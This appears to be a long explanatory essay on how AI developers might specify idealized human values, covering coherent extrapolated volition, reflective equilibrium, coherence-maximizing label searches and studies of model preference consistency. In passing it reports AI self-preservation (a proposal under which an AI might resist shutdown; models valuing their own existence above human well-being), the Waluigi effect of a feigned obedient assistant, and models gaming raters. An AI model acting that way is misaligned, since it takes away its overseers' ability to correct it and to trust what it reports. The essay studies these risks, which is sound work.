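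Yudkowsky worried about extrapolating too far. He used "spread" for extrapolations that could have several results, "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. All three should make an AI more reluctant to act, and more reluctant to promote something than to prevent a loss. Suppose it is 80% likely that people's distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. The AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill their lives with them.

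In a passage quoted on LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree and keeps options open elsewhere. The word doesn't imply that the wishes will agree. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, so the procedure can end without an answer.

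### The chef and the vegetarian

The chef and the vegetarian disagree only about whether it is wrong to make an animal suffer for a meal. Suppose the chef has retired and has nothing to gain from his opinion, so step 2 of the narrow recipe doesn't filter it out. He also thinks scalding a dog would be cruel. Someone suggests the principle that animal suffering always matters, which fits what he thinks about the dog but not what he thinks about lobsters. He is surer about the lobsters than about the principle, so he replaces it with the principle that the only animals people owe kindness to are those they have taken into their homes. The new principle fits everything he believes, so the procedure stops.

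The vegetarian's principle is that nobody should cause suffering they could easily avoid. It fits everything she believes, so she has also reached equilibrium. But they still disagree.

We can instead extrapolate the chef's volition. Suppose boiling his first lobster as an apprentice made him sick, the other cooks laughed at him, and within a month he had persuaded himself that it didn't matter. He has forgotten this. He also despises people who go along with cruelty to avoid being laughed at, and hopes he isn't one of them. If he understood himself better, he would give up his view. He and the vegetarian would then agree, and an AI could act on their agreement.

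With a different past, the chef might have kept his opinion under both procedures. Wide reflective equilibrium could also have changed his mind, because a theory of how apprentices get used to things is the kind of background theory Daniels allows. But it would let him answer that a belief with an embarrassing origin can still be true. Yudkowsky's version gives more weight to the kind of person he wishes he were.

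The chef's present judgments and the facts about lobsters were the same in both cases. A developer who asks for "what people would think on reflection" has not specified a procedure, and in this example the choice of procedure determines whether anyone objects to boiling lobsters alive.

### Why idealization looks cheap

Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition, counted from "our wish", is 47 words or 298 characters long. That is 2,384 bits, just over half the length of the program that taught Olmo3 32B to do school mathematics. If a pretrained model interprets the definition as Yudkowsky intended and needs no further facts about people, the gap between idealized values and described morality is at most about 2,400 bits plus a constant, however complicated the resulting values are.

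He made a similar argument himself on a page about "fully updated deference", now on the discussion site LessWrong. The page is mainly about whether an AI that is unsure of its goals would let people switch it off. In passing, he suggests that a rule that would arrive at human values after taking in all the available evidence could plausibly be much shorter than a full description of those values.

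Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but they could agree to give it the rules for weighing evidence and let it find the answer. Those rules are short, and neither scientist needs to know the answer to write them down. In the same way, people who disagree about morality might agree on how to settle their disagreements.

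The comparison is weaker than it looks. The electron has a mass whatever scientists think, and they can tell a good measurement from a bad one without knowing the answer. In ethics, people often disagree about the method for the same reasons they disagree about the conclusion. For example, someone who thinks compassion reveals moral truth will want different rules of reflection from someone who thinks it clouds judgment.

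Yudkowsky also cautions on his page that, as of 2017, nobody had offered a formal rule of this kind that had not been "immediately shot down". Coherent extrapolated volition was only an informal suggestion, and it didn't look simple when expressed as a function of an AI's sense data. In 2004 he had described writing it as an ordinary computer program as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) similarly observes that philosophers had discussed reflective equilibrium widely but had made almost no attempt to state it formally.

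This caveat matters less once a pretrained model is available. A rule that starts from raw sense data has to define a person, a wish and a belief before it can mention what people would wish if their beliefs were true. Arbital describes even terms such as "know more" as seeming complicated and value-laden, and proposes building an AI that can learn what its makers mean, then telling it to carry out the extrapolation. Language models have gone a long way towards meeting that condition. They learned from ordinary writing how people use "know" and "want", so many of the definitions that a formal rule would need are already in the parameters, and the rule doesn't have to spell them out.

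But a description can also be short because it leaves out most of what has to be decided. Critics have made this complaint about wide reflective equilibrium, which Peter Singer called "close to vacuous". If the method is to consider every argument and accept the good ones, it is hard to see who would disagree. T. M. Scanlon largely accepted the charge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but he pointed out that the method does forbid declaring in advance that one class of judgments is beyond question or that another doesn't count. Even with that restriction, the method leaves a great deal to whoever does the reflecting.

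### What the 47 words leave open

A pretrained model can probably interpret "our wish" as the wish of humanity. The later Arbital page specifies all the people now alive, and leaves out animals and the dead. Its reasoning on animals is that if people ought to care about them, they will after extrapolation, and the animals will be protected that way. A reader replied with other options, including everyone who has ever lived, every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and people weighted by their present influence. A model can understand all of these, but ordinary usage doesn't determine which one "our" means. A developer could specify the choice in a few bits.

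"Knew more" is easy to apply when Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. If he knew where the diamond was, he would want box B. It is less clear what counts as knowing more about a lobster. The chef might learn that its nervous system reacts to boiling water, or he might somehow feel what it feels. Firth's observer can do both. Yudkowsky's definition mentions only knowledge, and a person could know every fact about pain but imagine it poorly. Whoever writes the procedure has to decide whether the improvement includes vivid imagination.

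The phrase "thought faster" leaves out the hardest decision, which is how to distinguish arguments that improve people's opinions from anything that merely changes them. Yudkowsky means the phrase to cover thinking better as well, and the later account has people consider all the arguments. But some things change minds without being good arguments. Arbital gives the example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the viewer's brain. The extrapolation should ignore the spirals and keep the valid arguments.

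A pretrained model could apply such a test to the spirals, and to threats, bribes and most flattery, because people have written a great deal about manipulation. It would have more trouble with a film of a lobster trying to climb out of the pot. The film is accurate and may show the chef something he has avoided thinking about, but it may also upset him so much that he can't think at all. Rawls's filter removes judgments that people make when they are upset, but the Harvard handout notes that moral outrage might detect a serious wrong more accurately than a calm mood does. Singer draws nearly the opposite lesson from experiments on moral emotion, arguing that some strong reactions are left over from our evolutionary past and deserve no weight.

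Arbital's answer is to tell valid arguments from invalid ones using the conditions that people themselves would endorse. This may be the right kind of answer, but it needs a starting point. If these are the conditions people endorse now, the test will include their current mistakes about persuasion. If they are the conditions people would endorse after considering the valid arguments, the test already assumes the distinction it is meant to draw.

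This decision could also require a long description, because people's sense of the difference between argument and manipulation may depend on as many separate considerations as their sense of a good friendship. The brief procedure would then contain a second complex value. The model might already contain much of that description, but it has learned how people describe manipulation today, which is itself part of described morality.

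"Were more the people we wished we were" works well for Fred, who already believes that hatred is a bad reason to kill. It works less well for a gay man who grew up in a strict church and wishes he weren't attracted to men. Under a literal reading, the AI would extrapolate him without the attraction. With more self-understanding, he might lose the wish instead. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. A model can explain both readings, and most readers today would probably prefer the second, but the phrase doesn't require it.

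Yudkowsky also wanted people to mature together, because a person who grew up alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what humanity wants. Social life can make people kinder, but it can also make them worse, so he allowed the procedure to leave out some influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. A model following the procedure would have to decide whether to leave out other influences too, such as a religious revival, an advertising campaign or a strike, and each decision involves a moral judgment.

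The part about wishes that "cohere rather than interfere" requires a way to weigh people's wishes against one another. Yudkowsky suggested that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, but he gave no scale for measuring strength. Arbital mentions a model in which extrapolated people bargain like members of a parliament, and if they fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to be dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning about this fallback and credited Thomas Cederborg for the warning.

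Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If bargaining fails, the other 99% face a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of that hell. Their expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% everything else they want in return for being spared. A single clause about what happens when bargaining fails could therefore let a small and very cruel minority control the future, and a model would have to make up such a clause if nobody had written it.

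The last phrases, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" and the matching one about interpretation, allow people's improved judgment to revise the procedure itself, which could settle whatever the other words leave open. This would save the developer a lot of writing if every reasonable first reading led to the same final one. But if people extrapolated under different first readings would each endorse the reading they started from, the developer still has to choose a first reading.

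### Targets in developers' documents

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. The company uses words such as "good" and "ethical" there in their ordinary sense, rather than defining them by any of these procedures. If ordinary moral talk refers to something definite, such as a universal moral truth or a privileged consensus among human beings, then Anthropic means that. It adds that the true situation is probably more complicated, and doesn't try to settle what the words ultimately refer to.

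This description is extremely short because it relies almost entirely on the model's grasp of the word "good". The constitution is more specific about method. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open, much like unsolved questions of fact, and to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is reflective equilibrium, though the constitution doesn't use the term. Anthropic also wants any growth in Claude's ethics to take forms that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognize and endorse. This resembles Arbital's test for valid arguments and also needs a starting point.

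For conduct, the constitution partly settles the question that step 4 of the narrow recipe leaves open. Claude should, as a strong default, act conventionally and respect norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying and exploitation. If its reasoning seriously conflicts with those norms, it should treat this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. Claude can therefore explore a wide equilibrium in thought, but it should usually act on the shared judgment when the two conflict.

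This default is a sensible precaution as long as an argument against a basic norm is more likely to be a clever mistake than a moral discovery. But Claude would also keep acting on described morality in cases where reflection had overturned a basic norm. A society that accepted slavery could have written the same default, and a model that followed it would have kept respecting the slaveholders' norms.

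Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, wanted developers to adopt Daniels's version openly. He thought they already do something similar, since they begin with a mass of conflicting human judgments, filter them, apply general principles and test the results. But he objected that they use the principles to correct the model's behaviour without revising the principles in light of particular cases. He proposed that developers use principles and judgments about particular cases to correct each other, and let background theories overrule either. For example, research on how wording sways people might lead developers to discount a judgment they had trusted.

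Brophy wrote before the 2026 constitution, which answers part of his objection. Anthropic expects to revise the document and has asked Claude models for comments on it. But the company still decides which comments to accept, and neither the constitution nor Brophy's general scheme includes a rule for choosing between a firm judgment and an attractive principle when they conflict. Brophy's proposal gives developers a good reason to keep revising, but it doesn't determine where the revisions should end.

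Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could do some of the reflecting. They can already compare principles, think of counterexamples, point out inconsistent judgments and restate a conflict from several points of view. But he warns that a model may produce a polished reconciliation where people still disagree. For example, a model asked to reconcile the chef and the vegetarian might propose that cooks should treat every lobster with respect. Both could accept that even though the chef would still boil lobsters alive.

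## Making a model's judgments consistent

Requiring a model to give a definite answer to every question exposes disagreements that a word like "respect" can obscure. A program can then measure how consistent the answers are and search for a more consistent set. Developers can already compute this part of idealization without new facts or human labels.

### Coherence in bits

Qiu and colleagues define a policy as a choice of one answer for each question on a list. To measure its coherence, they show a pretrained model the first question and record the probability of the policy's answer. They then add that answer to the prompt, ask the second question, and continue until the model has predicted each answer from all the earlier ones. For a policy π with answers a₁ to aₙ, the coherence is

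χ(π) = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Every term is zero or negative, and a sum closer to zero means that the answers are easier to predict from one another. The product of the probabilities is the probability of the whole policy, so the negative of coherence is the number of bits that arithmetic coding needs to store the policy. The most coherent policy therefore has the shortest such description. In theory the order of the questions makes no difference, but it somewhat affects a real language model, and nobody has put a limit on the resulting error.

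Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts which sauces people use. It assigns these probabilities to the possible pairs of answers:

| | Mayonnaise on the burger | Mustard on the burger | Another sauce on the burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with the fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup with the fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Another sauce with the fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

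The 30% of people who like mayonnaise all choose it for both questions, and the other 70% split evenly among four combinations of mustard and ketchup. Mayonnaise is therefore the least likely answer to each question taken separately, at 0.30 against 0.35 for each alternative, but mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175, or −2.51, for every other possible pair, so it takes 1.74 bits to store instead of 2.51.

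If the questionnaire had offered only "mayonnaise" and "something else", answering "something else" on both would have a probability of 0.7 and take 0.51 bits, so mayonnaise would lose. The result would change because the options group the answers differently, even though people's tastes are the same. Similarly, on moral questions, a minority that follows one strict rule could beat a majority that rejects the rule but disagrees about the exceptions.

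### Changing one answer at a time

A list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, far too many to compare. Qiu and colleagues search them with a standard method called Gibbs sampling:

1. Start with any set of answers.
2. Pick a question at random and remove its answer.
3. Show the model all the other questions with their current answers, and draw a new answer from its probabilities.
4. Insert the new answer and return to step 2.

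A setting called β controls how strongly the loop favours probable answers by raising each probability to the power β and rescaling. A long enough run would spend 30% of its time on the mayonnaise pair with β at 1, and 98% with β at 10.

The loop can also get stuck. If it starts with mustard and ketchup, it can reach the mayonnaise pair only through a mixture such as mayonnaise on the burger and ketchup with the fries, which the table rules out. Even if each mixture had a probability of 0.001, the loop would switch the burger to mayonnaise only about once in 350 attempts with β at 1, and almost never with β at 10. The proof that the loop favours coherent policies assumes that the loop can reach every policy, but doesn't show that it will do so quickly. People who change their whole outlook face a similar obstacle, since giving up one belief may make the rest fit worse until the others change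 too.

Debate applies the same loop to two copies of a model. One copy explains why a claim is right, the other explains why it is wrong, and each rewrites its argument in response to the other's.

### What the accuracy bound requires

Coherent answers need not be correct. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the method that also uses labels. It assumes that there is one correct policy, and that somebody has labelled N questions drawn independently and at random from the list. The method then picks the policy with the best combination of accuracy on those labels and coherence. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of all questions that this policy gets right is at least

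1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2L + log₂ e

and L is the number of bits needed to describe the correct policy under the model. The less probable the model finds the correct answers, the larger L becomes and the less the bound guarantees.

In the earlier thousand-question example, the described answers took 152 bits and the idealized ones 310. If δ is 5%, the bound guarantees 90% accuracy only with about 62,000 labels for the described answers and about 125,000 for the idealized ones. Anyone who could collect that many labels could label the 1,000 questions directly. The bound is more useful for showing whether accuracy should rise or fall than for predicting its value.

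In practice, people use these methods without labels. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this works because the pretrained model has already learned many correct answers from its training text, and these take the place of labels. They give a heuristic argument for a conjecture about when the versions with and without labels produce the same result. The explanation is plausible for arithmetic, where most published answers are right. But the moral answers in the training text are described morality, so they can't take the place of labels for idealized values where the two differ.

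### Reflective equilibrium as a search

Philosophers had begun building formal models of reflective equilibrium a few years earlier. Qiu and colleagues trace these attempts to Claus Beisbart's 2021 model, which combined classical logic with optimization. Finnur Dellsén added probabilities in 2024. Others ran simulations to study when people who each seek their own equilibrium end up agreeing. Richard Lohse represented these people's beliefs in formal logic, while Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter used simple programs that sort cases into categories. All these models use very simple beliefs and usually involve no learning.

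With a language model, the beliefs can be ordinary sentences. The list can include a general question, such as whether it is wrong to cause avoidable suffering, and a particular one about boiling lobsters. When the two answers conflict, the loop tends to change whichever one the model assigns a lower probability given everything else. This supplies a rule for choosing which answer to change, which the narrow recipe lacks, but it uses the model's probabilities instead of the person's own confidence in each belief.

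This rule can resolve the contradiction in the majority view of the vegetarian, the chef and the student. Suppose a model has learned that 40% of people answer all three lobster questions as the vegetarian does, 35% as the chef does and 25% as the student does. No individual gives the majority's contradictory set of answers, so the model assigns it a probability of zero. The vegetarian's policy is the most coherent, at 1.32 bits. If five people in a hundred moved from the vegetarian's view to the chef's, the chef's policy would be the most coherent. The method removes the contradiction, but it decides the moral question by how many people hold each view.

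### Internal coherence maximization

The search that Alizadeh and colleagues used to draw moral verdicts from base models is called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced it as a way to train a model on labels that it produces itself. ICM scores a set of true-or-false labels by

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

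where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. Mutual predictability is close to coherence, but the model predicts each label from all the others, including the later ones. Philosophers have had a related argument about whether beliefs in reflective equilibrium may support each other in both directions, since this could make the justification circular.

The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then picks an example, assigns the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help it escape poor solutions, the search also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as it goes on.

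The contradiction check uses simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct and that two replies can't each be better than the other. Without the check, the search may give every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless. This nearly always happened when Wen and colleagues removed the check from a task about choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

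They trained Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on reference or human labels:

| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on reference or human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing an author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% |

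People got only 60% on the last task, so ICM can bring out abilities that human labellers lack. In the test of helpful replies, however, the correct answers were majority votes of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM beat the human labels at predicting the majority, so it recovered the common view with individual quirks removed.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

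"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" includes a task designed to make ICM fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. The model didn't associate good poems with the sun, and making its labels more consistent could not create that preference. If people's idealized values depend on something that the model doesn't already associate with the word "good", ICM will fail to elicit them for the same reason.

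### When coherence improves the answers and when it doesn't

Qiu and colleagues tested their own loop on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, using sets of 100 school mathematics problems. In the best configuration, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. On problems outside the set, it rose from about 30% to 40%. In early trials, the loop sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues drew each new answer from an equal mixture of two probability distributions, one based on the current answers and one based on the original prompt.

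In another experiment, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judged GPT-5's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 had written some of them honestly and others under an instruction to be wrong but convincing. When the small model judged the solutions one at a time, it assigned higher probabilities to the wrong ones. But honest solutions to related problems predicted one another better than wrong ones did, so a measure based on coherence favoured the honest ones. This is impressive, since the small model could hardly have followed the mathematics. The result may not extend to lies that occur naturally. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because a false step tends to conflict with other things that are true, whereas an unkind moral outlook need not conflict with anything else on the list.

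In a third experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from somebody who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which barely changed. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually produced phrases such as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setup in which the effect was clearest, and that two others gave less consistent results. A developer who made moral judgments coherent in this way would still have to choose the questions carefully, since even a minority of them can influence which outlook takes over.

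### Whose inconsistencies disappear

Coherence optimization is a step towards idealized values that needs very little description, because the loop fits on a few lines and the model supplies everything except the questions. But it needs a lot of computation. The photosynthesis experiment required 32,768 answers for its 16 questions.

The harder problem is that a model trained to predict people also predicts their inconsistencies. Many people condemn cruelty to animals but buy the cheapest chicken. A good model of their writing predicts both, so a policy that approves of both may be highly coherent in Qiu and colleagues' sense. Optimization removes contradictions that come from mixing different people's views, but can leave those that a typical person holds. ICM can catch some of these, but only if somebody has written a check for them, and no simple check covers the chicken example.

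In the thousand-question example, if the model treats the answers as independent, its most probable policy is described morality. Qiu and colleagues argue that the correct policy must be more probable than an average policy drawn from the model, but need not be the model's most likely answer to every question. An average policy takes 469 bits and the idealized answers take 310, so they easily meet this condition. Without labels, optimization would still choose the described answers. It could choose the idealized ones only if the model judged that the described answers fit together so badly that they took more bits in total than the idealized ones.

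Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence might lead to a neat falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that new ideas and observations expose such falsehoods, and that the pretrained model already contains enough knowledge to make most of them improbable. Their example is slavery, whose defenders came into conflict with the idea that everyone has rights. But a slaveholder could also restore consistency by denying that enslaved people had those rights, and many did. Whether rejecting slavery or denying those rights is more coherent depends on the model, and a model trained only on the slaveholders' books might well assign a higher probability to the slaveholders' view.

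A human rights test by Alizadeh and colleagues is the best evidence that consistency can correct a prejudice. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Base models gave the wrong answer 12.0% of the time and post-trained chat models 9.9%, while ICM's labels were wrong 4.1% of the time. This suggests that where the models' judgments already gave a right to most groups, ICM's search extended it to the groups they had left out.

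The correct answer was the same for every group, however, which favours any method that rewards uniform labels. Some of the "errors" may also have been reasonable, because "have the right" could refer to existing legal rights. When the statements used "should have the right" instead, all the models made far fewer mistakes. Compared with the base and chat models, ICM reduced mistakes least for groups defined by religion, sexual orientation or gender identity, about which views in the training text presumably differ most.

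A search for consistent labels can also find a distinction other than the one the developer wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort fact-checked political statements by either truth or political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning whichever one the prompt specified. The methods did not include ICM, which needs a lot of compute, but did include a procedure that needs less and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work.

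Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about what should be done. They wanted confident answers about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the politics, but no method reliably gave both. A developer who asks which claims people would accept on reflection could therefore get a consistent, confident list of claims that one political side already accepts.

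### Whether models are already consistent

None of this would be necessary if models became consistent on their own as they grew. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that this was happening. They asked 23 models to say which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic coffee mug. They repeated each comparison 20 times, 10 times in each order. They used some of the choices to estimate a score, with its uncertainty, for each of 500 outcomes, and then checked whether the scores predicted the remaining choices.

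For GPT-4o, the scores predicted 92.0% of these choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that chose at random. The scores also predicted choices better for models that did better on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples formed a cycle, where the model preferred one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Consistent preferences were not necessarily good, since some of the models valued their own existence more than human well-being.

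Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that scores fitted to a fixed set of outcomes don't show whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new ones. They turned 100 of the outcomes into "value ladders", each with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. In an example from the research group's own presentation of the study (MINT Lab, *Incoherent Values?*), the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The bottom rung is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top rung is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

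The models compared every rung 20 times with each of 30 unrelated outcomes, one of which was saving an alligator from death. If a model prefers more happiness to less, it should choose the human's happiness over the alligator at least as often when the happiness is greater. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model with an optional reasoning mode, broke this rule twice. It chose the human less often when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the happiest feeling of the person's life to an even happier one.

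Each model produced 3,000 such sequences of seven rungs. Ajayi and colleagues' main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of sequences in which the model's preference for the ladder outcome never fell from one rung to the next. The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, helped most of the models that they tested both ways:

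| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Performance did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger standard model whether reasoning was on or off, and Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more consistent, but they did not test this.

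The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Strict monotonicity is a severe test because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, only 61% of sequences would pass. Preferences can therefore follow a clear general pattern and still often fail the test. The studies disagree more seriously about the effect of model size, but the evidence against a steady gain comes largely from three models in one family.

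A sequence that never changes also passes the test. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically reliable upward trend. It may have had good reason to prefer some of the unrelated outcomes to every rung of a ladder, but a model whose choices didn't depend on the rung would also pass.

GLM-4.5 Base, the only pretrained model in the study, had the lowest score, 10.1%. MINT Lab takes this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and that post-training selects among them. That would fit the evidence that post-training narrows the range of views a model expresses. But Ajayi and colleagues scored this model from its probabilities, which can show dips too small to change any choice. Its sequences also followed a rising curve more closely than the average model's did, so it may be less inconsistent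 than its score suggests.

Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average was 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for personal freedom, where reasoning had hardly helped. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the comparison uses only four ladders for the first subject and three for the second.

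Most of the information needed to repair the reversals is already in the models. When Ajayi and colleagues had them compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A short program could use those direct comparisons to find and remove the reversals. But suppose a model chooses the happiest feeling of a person's life over the alligator, and then chooses the alligator over an even happier feeling. The program can remove this reversal by changing either choice, but one change makes ten minutes of extraordinary happiness worth more than the alligator's life and the other makes it worth less. Coherence optimization would pick the change to which the model assigns a higher probability, which in a pretrained model depends on what people have already written.

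## Testing whether a model can go beyond the values in its text

A pretrained model's probabilities depend on what people have already written, but idealized values may include conclusions that nobody has reached yet. A developer who wants those conclusions needs to know whether a model can go beyond the text it was trained on, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the model.

### Asking for a considered judgment

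Oleg Trott (2024), in *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, proposed aligning a superhuman AI with a single sentence. The developer prompts a very good language model to behave like a chatbot whose goal is to do what some person X would have wanted, "having considered this carefully for a while". The developer chooses X, and Trott would probably include other people he respects as well as himself, in case his own judgment is poor. The instruction refers to X as they were before the AI became superhuman, so the AI would gain nothing by manipulating X into wanting something easier.

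The instruction has 94 characters, or 752 bits, less than a third of the length of Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition. A commenter congratulated Trott on reinventing that proposal for a single person. Trott expected the instruction to work better as models improved, because a model with a better grasp of language would interpret it more precisely. He did not think such an AI would starve everyone while obeying the law, since no reasonable person would have wanted that. He thought it might resist a shutdown if it concluded that X would have wanted it to.

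The main reply was that a base model steered by a prompt alone, as Trott had suggested, continues the prompt rather than following it as an instruction. It outputs whatever text would probably come next if the prompt appeared somewhere on the internet. The thread's example is a web page headed "Notes From a Prompt Factory". On the internet of 2024, the text after that heading would be a story about an imaginary prompt factory, since nobody had notes from a real one. A better model would predict this more accurately, and so would be more likely to write fiction.

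Trott answered that people are clumps of molecules that follow physical laws, and it is still reasonable to say they have goals. The response was that describing a person by molecules and describing them by goals lead to the same predictions. If a man wants an apple from a high branch, a detailed simulation of his molecules would show him fetching a ladder and picking it. But a perfect prediction of internet text after Trott's instruction would show only what people tend to write after such an instruction, which may be nothing like what X would have wanted.

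Trott then asked whether the argument was simply that nobody can trust a model trained on the internet, because some of the internet is made up. The argument is narrower. People who publish proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers usually get them right, so a model that predicts their text will usually get it right too. Anyone who published blueprints for a working fusion power plant in 2024 was mistaken or writing fiction, because nobody knew how to build one. The best prediction of such a page was therefore a blueprint that wouldn't work, and a base model that produced a working one would have been predicting text badly.

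X's considered opinion about lobsters is more like the blueprint than the proof. People publish accounts of changing their minds about eating animals, but someone who thought hard about it and went on boiling lobsters is less likely to write an essay about it. If asked what the chef would conclude, a base model will probably produce a conversion story like the published ones, whatever he would actually have concluded.

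The thread also mentions the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's malicious counterpart in Nintendo's games. A prompt that describes a careful, obedient assistant may lead a base model to write about a treacherous one, because stories often establish a rule and then have a character break it. The two assistants have nearly the same description length. Specifying somebody who does what X would have wanted may take many bits, but specifying somebody who only pretends to takes very few more.

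### New work by reasoning models

These objections apply in full to base models, but less to models that have had further training in reasoning. Rewarding correct answers makes the reasoning that leads to them more likely, even if nobody on the internet would have written that reasoning. A current assistant would also treat Trott's sentence as an instruction rather than the opening of a story, because post-training has taught it to.

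By late 2026, AI systems had answered questions that no text had answered. In September, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can break down. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents. The proof took them about 88 hours, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, took another 17.

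It is harder to establish how much of this was new. Simon Willison (2026) recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year using commercial AI models, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of a solution. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had used the drafts that the pair had entered into Codex, the company's coding tool. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but says he got no answer about whether it had trained on the drafts. If it had, some of the ideas may already have been in its training text.

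The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a clearer case. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

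Language models can therefore do original work, which the commenter who distinguished Definition 1 from Definition 2 thought GPT-4 could not do. The fusion blueprint argument is no longer evidence that a model is limited to what people already know how to do.

But no program checks ethical arguments the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, so rewards for conclusions about lobsters would have to be based on somebody's present opinion about which conclusions sound well considered. A model trained on those rewards might learn to write whatever its raters take for deep thought. This would be the same problem as in the prompt factory, except that the model would be matching its raters' expectations instead of those found on the internet.

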